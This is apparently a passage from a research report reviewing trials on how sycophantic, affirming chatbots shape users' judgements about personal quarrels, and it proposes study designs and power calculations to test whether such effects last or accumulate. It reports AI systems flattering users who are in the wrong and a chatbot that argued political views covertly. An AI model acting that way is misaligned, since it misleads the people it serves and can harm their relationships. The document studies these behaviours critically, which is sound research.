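One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered it. The researchers had chosen a subject related to everyday worries about work and money, and they added news stories and conversation starters about the economy when they saw how few people the subject was reaching.

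The rarity of covert argument explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert argument was also a weaker treatment because it was shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people gave their views immediately after it, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks earlier. Covert argument had an effect of 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. The effect may have faded with time, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others.

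Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest, but their views did not change more. The trial was a weak test of whether the effect builds up, though, because the treated group averaged only about 2.3 conversations that mentioned basic income, or one every 24 days. If each conversation's effect had a half-life of 7 days, less than a tenth of it would remain by the next mention.

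Effects lasted longer when people discussed a subject on purpose. During the four preliminary weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded by the same proportion each week, its half-life would be about four weeks, so the effects of weekly conversations would overlap.

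Marta's conversations are more like those about social media, because she raises the quarrel herself and wants to talk about it. The chatbot also tells her something she would like to believe, so it doesn't have to introduce an unwelcome opinion covertly. The weak effect of covert political argument therefore gives little reason to expect that affirmation will have a weak effect on people who regularly ask for advice.

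Most conversations with chatbots are not about relationships or personal matters, though. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6 per cent of conversations in a sample from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, and 12 per cent of those concerned relationships. An automated grader found sycophancy in a quarter of the relationship conversations. Multiplying these shares gives about one conversation in 550 that was both about a relationship and sycophantic.

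At that rate, an average user would almost never receive two sycophantic replies close together. Even someone who brought a quarrel to Claude every week would get a sycophantic conversation about once a month. If the effect of each one had a 7-day half-life, about 6 per cent of it would remain by the next.

This calculation probably understates some users' exposure. It counts excessive agreement, and milder approval must be more common. Sycophancy is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Anthropic found it in 18 per cent of guidance conversations in which people pushed back against Claude's answer, and in 9 per cent of the others. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21 per cent of those conversations. If Marta tends to argue until the chatbot agrees with her, she will receive much more affirmation than the average suggests.

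Newer models may affirm users less. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and found half as much sycophancy about relationships as in Opus 4.6. Those conversations were harder than usual, so the result is better evidence of the direction of change than of how often Marta would now be affirmed.

### Which effects grew and which did not

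| Outcome | Trial | Length | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by an affirming AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Grew |
| Certainty about one's own views | Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Did not grow |
| Humility, and rating oneself above average | Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | No significant effect at the end |
| How much more engaging a warm AI is than a cold one | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
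| Feeling understood by the AI | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Fell |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Grew, mostly in the last week |
| Closeness to the AI, and its perceived competence and usefulness | *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Grew |
| Political view under covert argument | Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | No clear growth |

Outcomes related to people's relationship with the chatbot increased, while those closer to moral self-assessment stayed level. This makes it less likely that a few weeks of affirmation greatly inflate people's general opinion of themselves, but it leaves open what happens to a judgement that someone revisits many times. If Marta asked about the birthday dinner every few days, each conversation could reinforce the same conclusion, and none of these trials would have detected that.

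The evidence for habituation is mostly about enjoyment. Marta might find the chatbot duller by the twelfth conversation and still believe what it tells her, perhaps even more readily if she has come to think of it as competent.

### Whether people go back for more

People tend to choose an affirming AI when they can compare it with others. In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. About 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. The order in which they tried the AIs made no difference.

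People who chose the affirming AI were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. If people return to an affirming AI mainly because they feel understood, telling them its advice is poor may not put them off.

People made these choices between three sharply different AIs after three turns with each. Cheng and colleagues also found that affirmation made people more willing to return, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the less affirming of two chatbots that both favoured the user. None of these studies followed people for weeks to see which chatbot they kept using.

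Longer trials suggest that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people want to do so again. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6 per cent, and the preference for a human fell by 10.3 per cent. Among those who could talk about anything, the rise was 9.5 per cent and the fall was 5.4 per cent. Neither preference changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. The chatbot had no instructions to be supportive, so ordinary conversations were enough to produce these changes. But the preferences are self-reported, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may still ring a friend when something goes wrong.

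Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of emotional conversations raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with conversations about policy. People who were sad to see the conversations end were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship.

There is less evidence on actual use. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who interacted more intensively with social chatbots at the start had about twice the odds of still using them at a later survey. How much people confided in the chatbot did not reliably predict continued use. The study did not assign how much people used the chatbots, so the heavier users may have continued because they liked them more from the beginning.

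Disagreement might drive some people away. Velez and colleagues' covertly argumentative chatbot made people slightly less willing (by 0.11 standard deviations) to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, although they sent about as many messages as the control group during the trial. They were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased. A chatbot that told Marta openly why Paul was hurt might not drive her away.

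A break from AI can also have effects that outlast it. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. During the break, they spent more time with other people and asked them for help with things they would otherwise have given to an AI. Most participants used AI mainly for work, so the trial can't show what giving up a chatbot's approval would do. But if Marta had no chatbot to consult for two weeks, she would be more likely to talk about the dinner with someone who knows Paul.

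## Study designs that separate lasting, fading and accumulating effects

A single trial could show whether repeated affirmation makes people like Marta more certain that they were right, and whether they stay certain after it stops. Researchers would have to vary when people receive affirmation, when it ends and when they are asked about the quarrel.

### Six groups

The trial would recruit people who have an unresolved quarrel with someone they expect to see again. A computer would randomly assign each person to one of six groups. Four of the groups would have twelve conversations with an AI, four a week for three weeks, the pace Ibrahim and colleagues used. Every conversation would return to the original quarrel, so that any effects on that one judgement could add up.

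| Group | Conversation 1 | Conversations 2–6 | Conversations 7–11 | Conversation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Affirming | None | None | None |
| Continuous | Affirming | Affirming | Affirming | Affirming |
| Stopped | Affirming | Affirming | Neutral | Neutral |
| Late | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Affirming |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| No AI | None | None | None | None |

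The Stopped group switches to neutral conversations instead of having none, much as patients in a drug trial may switch to a placebo. The Continuous, Stopped, Late and Neutral groups therefore all talk to an AI equally often and differ only in when it affirms them.

Researchers could give the affirming AI the instruction used in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). That instruction closely matches the one in Study 3, so the results would be easy to compare.

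Randomly assigning people to different AIs shows the effect of the AI they were given, but not the effect of what it wrote to them. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. Its replies become less rude with the therapist and more rude with the troll, so the two have very different conversations in the same condition. Researchers should therefore compare whole assigned groups rather than sort people by how much affirmation they received.

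People in the No AI group might also ask their own chatbot about the quarrel, and it would probably take their side. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and checked participants' ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. A simpler check is to ask people how often they use AI. *Tailored to you* repeated its analyses adjusting for these self-reports, and only four of 71 results crossed a significance threshold. In a trial about quarrels, it would be more useful to ask whether people had discussed the specific quarrel with another AI.

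### When to ask about the quarrel

In *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) warn that a study may miss an effect by measuring it before it has developed or after it has become too small to detect. They add that behavioural theory offers little guidance on when to measure.

The trial can also randomise the delay before people rate the quarrel, so that it doesn't rely on a single date. Some people in each group rate it straight after the twelfth session, and others one, four or twelve weeks later. People in the Single and No AI groups answer on the same dates. Because the delay is random, the four sets of answers show whether and how ratings change over time, and differences between the people who answer early and late can't explain any change.

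In the strictest version, each person gives only one rating, because people who stick to an earlier rating would make the effect look longer-lasting than it is. A few people from the Single, Neutral and No AI groups should give their only rating on the first day, to measure the initial effect of one conversation.

Researchers would also have to wait until after the last rating to tell participants that they had assigned the AI's stance. Some participants would then go more than three months without knowing that the AI had instructions to agree with them. That would be hard to justify unless the quarrels were minor.

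### What each time course predicts

The next table gives the expected effect on perceived rightness straight after the twelfth session, as a multiple of the same-day effect of one affirming conversation. The last column gives the effect in the Continuous group four weeks later. The rows with habituation assume, as before, that each affirming conversation adds 20 per cent less than the previous one.

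| Time course | Single | Continuous | Stopped | Late | Neutral and No AI | Continuous, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone before the next conversation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gone before the next conversation, with habituation | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasts, but repetition adds nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds up, with a 7-day half-life | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
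| Adds up, with a 7-day half-life and habituation | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lasts and adds up in full | 1 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The largest numbers are theoretical, because responses would reach the end of a 7-point scale first. The table is also based on the assumption that neutral conversations have no effect. If they do, the Neutral and No AI groups will differ, and researchers should compare the Single group with the No AI group and the other three affirmed groups with the Neutral group.

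### Testing for build-up

The test for build-up compares the Continuous and Late groups right after the twelfth session. Both groups have talked to an AI twelve times and have just had an affirming conversation, so they differ only in whether the first eleven conversations were affirming. If the Continuous group is surer of being right, the earlier affirmation has added to the effect of the latest conversation. If it is less sure, people have probably habituated to affirmation.

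Medical researchers use a similar comparison to test whether a drug changes the course of a disease or only relieves symptoms. *A Novel Approach to Delayed-Start Analyses for Demonstrating Disease-Modifying Effects* traces the idea to a study of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Patients who had taken a placebo for six weeks switched to tacrine. Six weeks later, they scored almost the same as patients who had taken it for all twelve weeks, so starting early had given no lasting advantage. Likewise, if the Late group catches up with the Continuous group after a single affirming conversation, the Continuous group's eleven earlier conversations had no lasting additional effect.

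Affirmation may have an unusual effect after eleven balanced conversations. Marta might find sudden approval especially convincing because the chatbot had seemed impartial until then, or she might wonder what had changed. To check for this, researchers can compare the gap in ratings between an affirming and a neutral conversation on the first day with the same gap after the twelfth session. If the two gaps are about the same, the earlier conversations made little difference.

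The gap between the Continuous and Late groups can also be small when effects are building up, if people are habituating at the same time. With a 7-day half-life and habituation, the Continuous group would be at 1.4 and the Late group at 1.0, even though each effect lasts long enough to overlap with the next. The Stopped group would still be at 0.8 instead of near zero, which would reveal the overlap.

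### Testing for persistence

The Stopped group had its last affirming conversation ten and a half days before the final session. If its members are still more confident of being right than those in the Neutral group, some of the effect has lasted. *Disease modification and Neuroprotection in neurodegenerative disorders* applies the same logic to drugs. Patients who stop a treatment decline to the level of untreated patients if it only relieved their symptoms, but not if it changed the course of their disease.

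Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease*, rank such withdrawal trials second, behind delayed-start trials. One of their reasons is that an effect may persist only because the drug leaves the body slowly. Here too, an effect still visible after ten days may be permanent or may have a half-life of a week, and the later ratings are needed to tell which.

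Neutral conversations could also reduce the effect faster than having no conversations would, for example by bringing up Paul's side of the evening. Researchers could test this by comparing the Stopped group with the Continuous group, which has no conversations after the twelfth. If the effect shrinks faster in the Stopped group during the trial than in the Continuous group afterwards, the neutral AI is probably correcting people's judgement.

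Some medical researchers prefer a different design. McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues (2016), in *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect*, examined 128 trials in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease and judged that none had convincingly shown a lasting change. They favoured following patients for a long time to see whether the gap between the treated and untreated groups keeps growing. Hazan and colleagues rank that design third because it can't separate early relief of symptoms from a change in the course of the disease.

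A widening gap between the Continuous and Neutral groups would be weak evidence that affirming AI has a permanent effect. If the effect has a 7-day half-life, the gap grows throughout the three weeks but has nearly disappeared four weeks later. Researchers can also stop the affirmation without depriving anyone of a medicine, which removes one of the main objections to withdrawal trials.

### Simpler trials that leave out some groups

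The cheapest alternative is to give two groups one conversation each and survey them again on a single later date. If the researchers also measured the effect on the first day, this shows how much of it remains on the later date. It can't show whether the effect is still fading or what effect repeated use has.

Another option is to have people talk to an affirming or neutral AI every day and rate the quarrel each time. This design needs a stopping phase to distinguish fading effects from lasting ones. In the table, the gap stays at 1 both when each effect disappears before the next conversation and when the first conversation changes people's minds for good and later ones add nothing.

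### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, everyone gets both treatments in random order, such as two weeks with an affirming AI and two with a neutral one. Because each person is compared with themselves, a crossover trial can need only half as many participants as an ordinary trial, or fewer, to reach the same precision, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*.

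A crossover trial, in which each person uses both AIs in turn, needs fewer participants, but its estimate is accurate only if the first AI's effect has worn off before people switch. Suppose the affirming AI raises people's ratings of how right they were by 1 point, and 0.4 points remain when they switch to the neutral AI. Relative to baseline, people who start with the affirming AI score 1.0 and then 0.4, a difference of 0.6. People who start with the neutral AI score 0 and then 1.0, a difference of 1.0. Averaging the two differences gives an estimated effect of 0.8 points instead of 1, and the estimate would be even lower if more of the effect remained at the switch.

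*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover trials only for stable conditions and for treatments whose effects disappear soon after treatment stops. A quarrel is not a stable condition, because an apology can't be undone. A crossover trial also can't test whether the effect of an affirming conversation lasts, because the design assumes that the effect fades before the next treatment begins.

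Researchers often leave a gap between the two treatments to let the first wear off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that they set the length of the gap from what they know about the treatment, such as the half-life of a drug. Nobody knows how long the effects of affirmation last. Researchers planning a trial of a three-week movement programme for young children had the same problem, since no standard gap exists for psychological treatments, and their protocol set a gap of six weeks.

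A crossover trial becomes much more useful if researchers add two sequences, one with the affirming AI in both periods and one with the neutral AI in both. The four sequences then resemble the Continuous, Stopped, Late and Neutral groups, and researchers can measure the leftover effect. But they must then compare different people with each other, so they lose most of the crossover design's advantage of needing fewer participants.

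### Randomising every session

A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns the treatment again on each occasion. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues proposed the design for health apps in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015). Each person might be randomised hundreds or thousands of times to get a message or not. In the HeartSteps trial, which Qian and colleagues describe, an app could suggest physical activity five times a day for 42 days. The researchers counted people's steps in the half-hour after each of the 210 occasions.

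The method also works for conversations with an AI. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with a simulated client, and after each session the system chose one of four review activities with equal probability. For Marta, a coin flip before each chat could decide whether the AI affirmed her or stayed neutral.

This design would measure the immediate effect of affirmation efficiently, because each person contributes many comparisons. It could also test for habituation by checking whether affirmation has less effect in later sessions or after several affirming sessions in a row. Researchers could also estimate a delayed effect by comparing Friday's ratings from people the AI affirmed on Monday with those from people it did not. But an earlier paper with the same main title, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing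 Digital Interventions* (2020), cautions that these delayed effects are averages over whatever treatments people received in between.

For the same reason, the design provides little evidence about steady affirmation. If a fair coin decided each of twelve sessions, only one person in 4,096 would get an affirming AI every time. Researchers would have to extrapolate from people who had both kinds of session, and a chatbot that praises Marta on Monday and stays impartial on Wednesday may affect her differently from one that always takes her side. Qian and colleagues recommend assigning people once, at the start, when the aim is to compare fixed policies such as always affirming and never affirming.

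### Encouraging people to change what they use

Researchers often can't control which AI people talk to, but they can randomly encourage some of them to switch. For example, they might invite a random half of a group of chatbot users to turn on a more supportive personality setting. The average difference in how the invited and uninvited halves judge their own conduct is the effect of the invitation. To estimate the effect of the setting, researchers divide that difference by how much the invitation increased the share of people using it.

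Velez and colleagues used this method to estimate how far covert political argument moved the people it reached. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so they divided the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 and got about 0.07 standard deviations.

The division is valid only if assignment affects opinions through those conversations alone and never makes anyone less likely to have one. The first condition could easily fail with affirming AI. Marta may take an invitation to use a supportive setting as a sign that she deserves support, even if she never opens the chatbot.

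Payment can cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI resembles an encouragement design, since they paid people to abstain and not everyone did. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of people asked to abstain for two weeks complied fully, compared with 92 per cent of those asked to abstain for one day. The bonus was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, so the groups differed in money as well as in AI use. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those who depend most on a chatbot's approval.

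### Chatbots in everyday use

The trial by Velez and colleagues was also a field experiment, in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Such a trial measures the combined effect of how often a subject comes up and how much each conversation changes people's minds. This is the most relevant figure for a company or regulator that wants to know how changing a chatbot would affect its users.

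A trial in which people use a chatbot as they normally would is a poor way to learn how the effect changes over time, because they decide when the exposure happens. The 1,422 people whose chatbot argued covertly had about 65 conversations each during the trial. In the chats that Zhao and colleagues collected, 3.2 per cent of conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. At that rate, each person in a similar trial of affirming AI would have about two relevant conversations in eight weeks, and these might concern different people, so researchers would need to recruit people who already take their quarrels to a chatbot.

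Participants may also be unusual. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. They had planned a second survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the effect of covert argument was so small. That was reasonable, but it meant they didn't measure whether the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted. A trial designed to study persistence should commit to the later survey regardless of the first survey's results.

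### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised effect *d* with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

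| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group | Recruits per group if 15% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 460 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,850 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 7,390 |

The gap between an affirming and a disapproving AI in Study 3 was about 0.6. The effect against a neutral AI could be much smaller, so it is safer to plan for an effect of 0.20. The strictest version of the trial needs a separate set of people for each combination of six groups and four dates, plus three sets who answer on the first day. With 460 recruits in each of these 27 sets, that is about 12,400 people.

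Researchers could roughly halve the number of participants needed by asking about the quarrel at recruitment and adjusting for those answers, if the answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ratings. However, people may remember their first answer. A less ambitious trial could test only for build-up, by measuring the Continuous, Late and Neutral groups straight after the last session. That would take about 1,380 people, nearly the same number as in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

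Strong build-up might be easy to detect. Suppose one affirming conversation has an effect of 0.20. If that effect has a half-life of 7 days, the Continuous group would end up 0.90 ahead of the Late group, and 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the half-life is 1.75 days, the Continuous group would be only 0.20 ahead, which again requires 390 people in each group.

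Persistence is harder to detect than the initial effect because the effect shrinks over time. If an effect of 0.20 has halved to 0.10 by the fourth week, detecting it then requires 1,570 people per group. It would therefore make sense to assign more people to the later dates than to the first.

### Why "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

Suppose the trial has 200 people per group on each date. Straight after the last session, the affirming AI's effect is 0.25, which is statistically significant. Four weeks later, a different 200 people per group show an effect of 0.15, which is not. These results don't establish that the effect faded, because the drop of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.14 and could easily be chance.

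The same mistake occurs in other fields. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* describes a trial in which lame cows became significantly less sensitive to pain after a painkiller, while cows given a placebo did not. The researchers emphasised this contrast, although a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake a fading effect for a lasting one. McGhee and colleagues found that researchers who took patients off a drug often treated the lack of a statistically significant decline as evidence of a lasting benefit. A real decline is unlikely to be statistically significant in a small trial, so researchers using this standard would most often conclude that effects last when their studies are weakest.

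To claim that an effect faded, researchers should test the change itself. Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston (2017) point out in *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* that most studies with an immediate and a delayed test are done to learn how the difference between groups changes over time. This test needs many more people because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. Detecting a fall in the difference from 0.20 to 0.10 takes about 3,140 people per group on each date if everyone answers only once. If the same people answer on both dates and their two ratings correlate at 0.7, about 940 per group are enough. That is a strong reason to ask at least some people twice, even though they may repeat their first answer.

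Researchers need a different test to claim that an effect has gone. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter, in either direction, and then testing whether the true effect is smaller than that. The 90 per cent confidence interval has to fit between these two bounds. Suppose the bounds are −0.10 and 0.10, and the estimate after twelve weeks is 0.02. With 1,250 people per group, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so any remaining effect is too small to matter. With 200 per group, it runs from −0.14 to 0.18, and researchers can't tell whether the effect has gone.

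The bounds need a justification. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used 0.10 because the team found no earlier evidence to guide the choice. A trial on quarrels could instead base its bounds on the smallest rise in perceived rightness that leads to fewer apologies. If the true effect is zero, bounds of 0.10 require about 1,710 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the effect lies within them.

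Researchers who expect the effect to last can also decide in advance how much of it must remain. Hazan and colleagues describe trials that require at least half of the early advantage to remain at the end. They acknowledge that half is arbitrary, but the threshold prevents researchers from calling an effect durable when only a small part of it is left.

### People who drop out

Losing 15 per cent of participants makes the results less precise, but it biases them only if those who leave differ from those who stay. Such a difference is quite likely in a study of quarrels. If Marta makes up with Paul, she may see no point in answering another survey about the dinner. If most people who reconcile stop answering, those who remain will mostly be people who still think they were right, and the effect will seem to last longer than it does.

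Dropout can also differ between groups. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of people in the AI groups did not complete all twelve sessions, while 10 per cent of the no-AI group did not complete both surveys. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, but their test result matches a comparison of only the three AI groups. The no-AI group had much less to do, so its dropout may have been of a different kind.

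The researchers handled missing answers with a standard method that assumes people who dropped out would have answered like those who stayed and had given similar answers earlier. They can't check this assumption without the missing answers, but they can calculate how much those answers could change the result.

The most cautious way to handle missing replies is to fill in the most extreme possible answers. Suppose 85 per cent of each group reply, and perceived rightness averages 5.0 after the affirming AI and 4.8 after the neutral one, a difference of 0.2. If all the missing people in the affirming group would have answered 1 and all those in the neutral group 7, the true difference is −0.73. If the reverse is true, it is 1.07. The method is safe, but this range is too wide to show whether perceived rightness was higher or lower after the affirming AI.

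A second method uses only the difference in response rates. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 per cent of the one-day group, so the two-week group had about 36 extra respondents among its 263. Researchers can calculate the effect twice, once without the 36 highest scorers in that group and once without the 36 lowest. The two results are valid bounds on the effect if the longer break made nobody less likely to reply.

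If scores follow a bell curve, these bounds lie about 0.25 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations during the break, so dropout alone could in principle explain the fall. Accounting for people's earlier answers would narrow the bounds. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results after giving more weight to respondents who resembled the dropouts, which makes a large bias less likely.

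When response rates are equal across groups, the second method removes nobody, so both bounds equal the estimate. Velez and colleagues came close, with 81 per cent of every group answering the final survey. Researchers could aim for equal rates in the six-group trial by paying everyone the same for each rating and giving the Single and No AI groups short tasks on the days when the others talk to an AI.

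## Measuring responsibility and not just an answer on a scale

Even a trial with the right groups and dates can mislead if people's ratings don't reflect what they believe or do. Suppose Marta reads eight replies that treat her cancellation as reasonable and, a minute later, rates herself 6 out of 7 for being in the right. She may have changed her mind, or she may be repeating the verdict she just read, giving the answer she thinks the researchers want, or judging herself kindly because the chat cheered her up.

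### Repeating the verdict

The usual measure of perceived rightness is a single question about whether the person's behaviour was "in the right or in the wrong". In the imagined dilemmas of Studies 2a and 2b, the AI's replies used nearly the same words, so participants could answer by copying the AI's verdict.

To check whether Marta is only repeating the AI's verdict, researchers can ask her questions the AI did not answer. She could divide 100 points of responsibility among herself, Paul and the circumstances, or list what Paul could fairly hold against her. If she is only repeating the verdict, these answers should change less than her rating does.

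Waiting a day also helps, because the chatbot's wording will be less fresh in her mind. But a delay alone can't show whether she was only repeating that wording on the first day or had really changed her mind and the change wore off overnight, so it works best together with the more detailed questions on the first day.

### Guessing what the researchers want

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is about and answer accordingly. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* uses Corneille and Lush's framework, which separates guessing the hypothesis, being motivated to act on that guess, and finding a way to do so. In Study 3, participants could easily choose a higher number, but guessing the hypothesis was harder because each participant encountered only one version of the AI.

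*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately gave people cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89. The average is close to the effect on repair intention in Study 3 (about 0.26) and well below the effect on perceived rightness (about 0.6).

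Large online experiments are more reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), researchers told some of the 2,254 participants the hypothesis of the study they were in, which was about sharing money, a moral dilemma or attitudes to a group. Participants believed what they were told, but their answers did not detectably change. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* reports the same result for five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants. Demand effects therefore probably don't explain most of the gap in perceived rightness, though none of these experiments asked people to judge their own part in a real quarrel.

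In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an affirming AI, and some saw a banner above the chat. The strongest banner warned that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong, and that this harms relationships. This nearly revealed the hypothesis to participants, yet perceived rightness (*d* = −0.09) and repair intention (*d* = −0.01) did not detectably change. However, a warning might make some people resist the AI and others try to confirm the researchers' expectations, and the two reactions could cancel out.

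A trial can also measure suspicion directly by asking people, before any explanation, what they think the study was testing. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and the researchers concluded that people had not noticed the attempt to influence them. This is a weaker check, because people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to influence them.

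Researchers can also deliberately create pressure to give the answer they expect. A World Bank blog post describes how de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this in seven online experiments with 19,000 participants. In a trial on quarrels, researchers could tell some participants that they expect high ratings of rightness and tell others that they expect low ones. If these explicit hints barely moved the ratings, participants' own guesses about what the researchers expect would be unlikely to explain a large effect.

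Researchers can collect later ratings by disguising the follow-up as an unrelated survey, as the canvassing experiment in Miami did. This is harder with a private quarrel, because if a stranger's survey asks Marta about Paul's birthday, she will know the question comes from the experiment. A general survey about friendships could instead ask her about recent disagreements with several people, including Paul.

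### Mood

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the affirming AI felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one. A good mood could raise Marta's opinion of her own conduct even if she found none of the chatbot's arguments convincing.

To check whether mood explains the change, researchers can add a group that has an equally pleasant chat about something else. If that group's ratings of the quarrel rise as much as the affirmed group's, mood is enough to explain the rise. Measuring mood and adjusting for it statistically is a weaker check. Marta may feel better because she has decided that she did nothing wrong, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

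A delay should help here too. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in how the AIs affected people's general emotional well-being, so the improvement in mood after each session probably didn't last long.

### From a rating to an apology

The available outcomes differ in how close they come to responsibility-taking.

| Outcome | What researchers can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rated rightness | How Marta judges the act | A higher number may only mean that she is surer |
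| Blame divided between the parties | Whether she blames herself less or Paul more | No evidence of what she will do |
| Letter to Paul, coded by people unaware of her group | Whether she admits fault in her own words | She need not send it |
| Apology actually sent | What she did | It may be insincere or undeserved |
| Paul's own report | Whether he thinks she took responsibility | He has his own side to defend |

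Asking people to divide blame is more informative if they can assign some of it to circumstances. Otherwise, every point Marta takes off her own share goes to Paul, even if she thinks her exhausting week was to blame. Including circumstances could also help explain how an affirming AI might raise perceived rightness without increasing blame of the other person, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not find such an increase.

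In the *Science* experiments, fewer people admitted fault in their letters after an affirming reply, but those letters were addressed to imaginary recipients. With a real quarrel, coders could read what Marta wrote to Paul. Researchers would first have to remove remarks such as "even the chatbot agreed with me" so that the coders couldn't tell which AI she had used.

Counting apologies can mislead. If researchers only asked Marta whether she had sent an apology, they would count "Sorry you were upset" as one. More apologies also aren't always better. If Paul had cancelled on her three times that year, an AI that talked her into taking all the blame would score well on this measure even though it had treated her badly.

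Paul's report is the only outcome in the table that doesn't come from the person who used the chatbot. It is also the hardest to get, because he has to agree to take part, and an invitation from researchers might itself restart the conversation or annoy him. Marta should name him before the computer assigns her to a group. If researchers asked for the name afterwards, people the AI had made feel blameless might be more willing to have the other person contacted, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

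### Whether people do what they intend

Repair intention is useful only so far as people act on it. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention did. If apologies followed the same ratio, the effect of about 0.26 on repair intention in Study 3 would correspond to one of about 0.14 on apologising. For example, if half the people who talked to the disapproving AI later apologised, about 44 per cent of those who talked to the affirming AI would.

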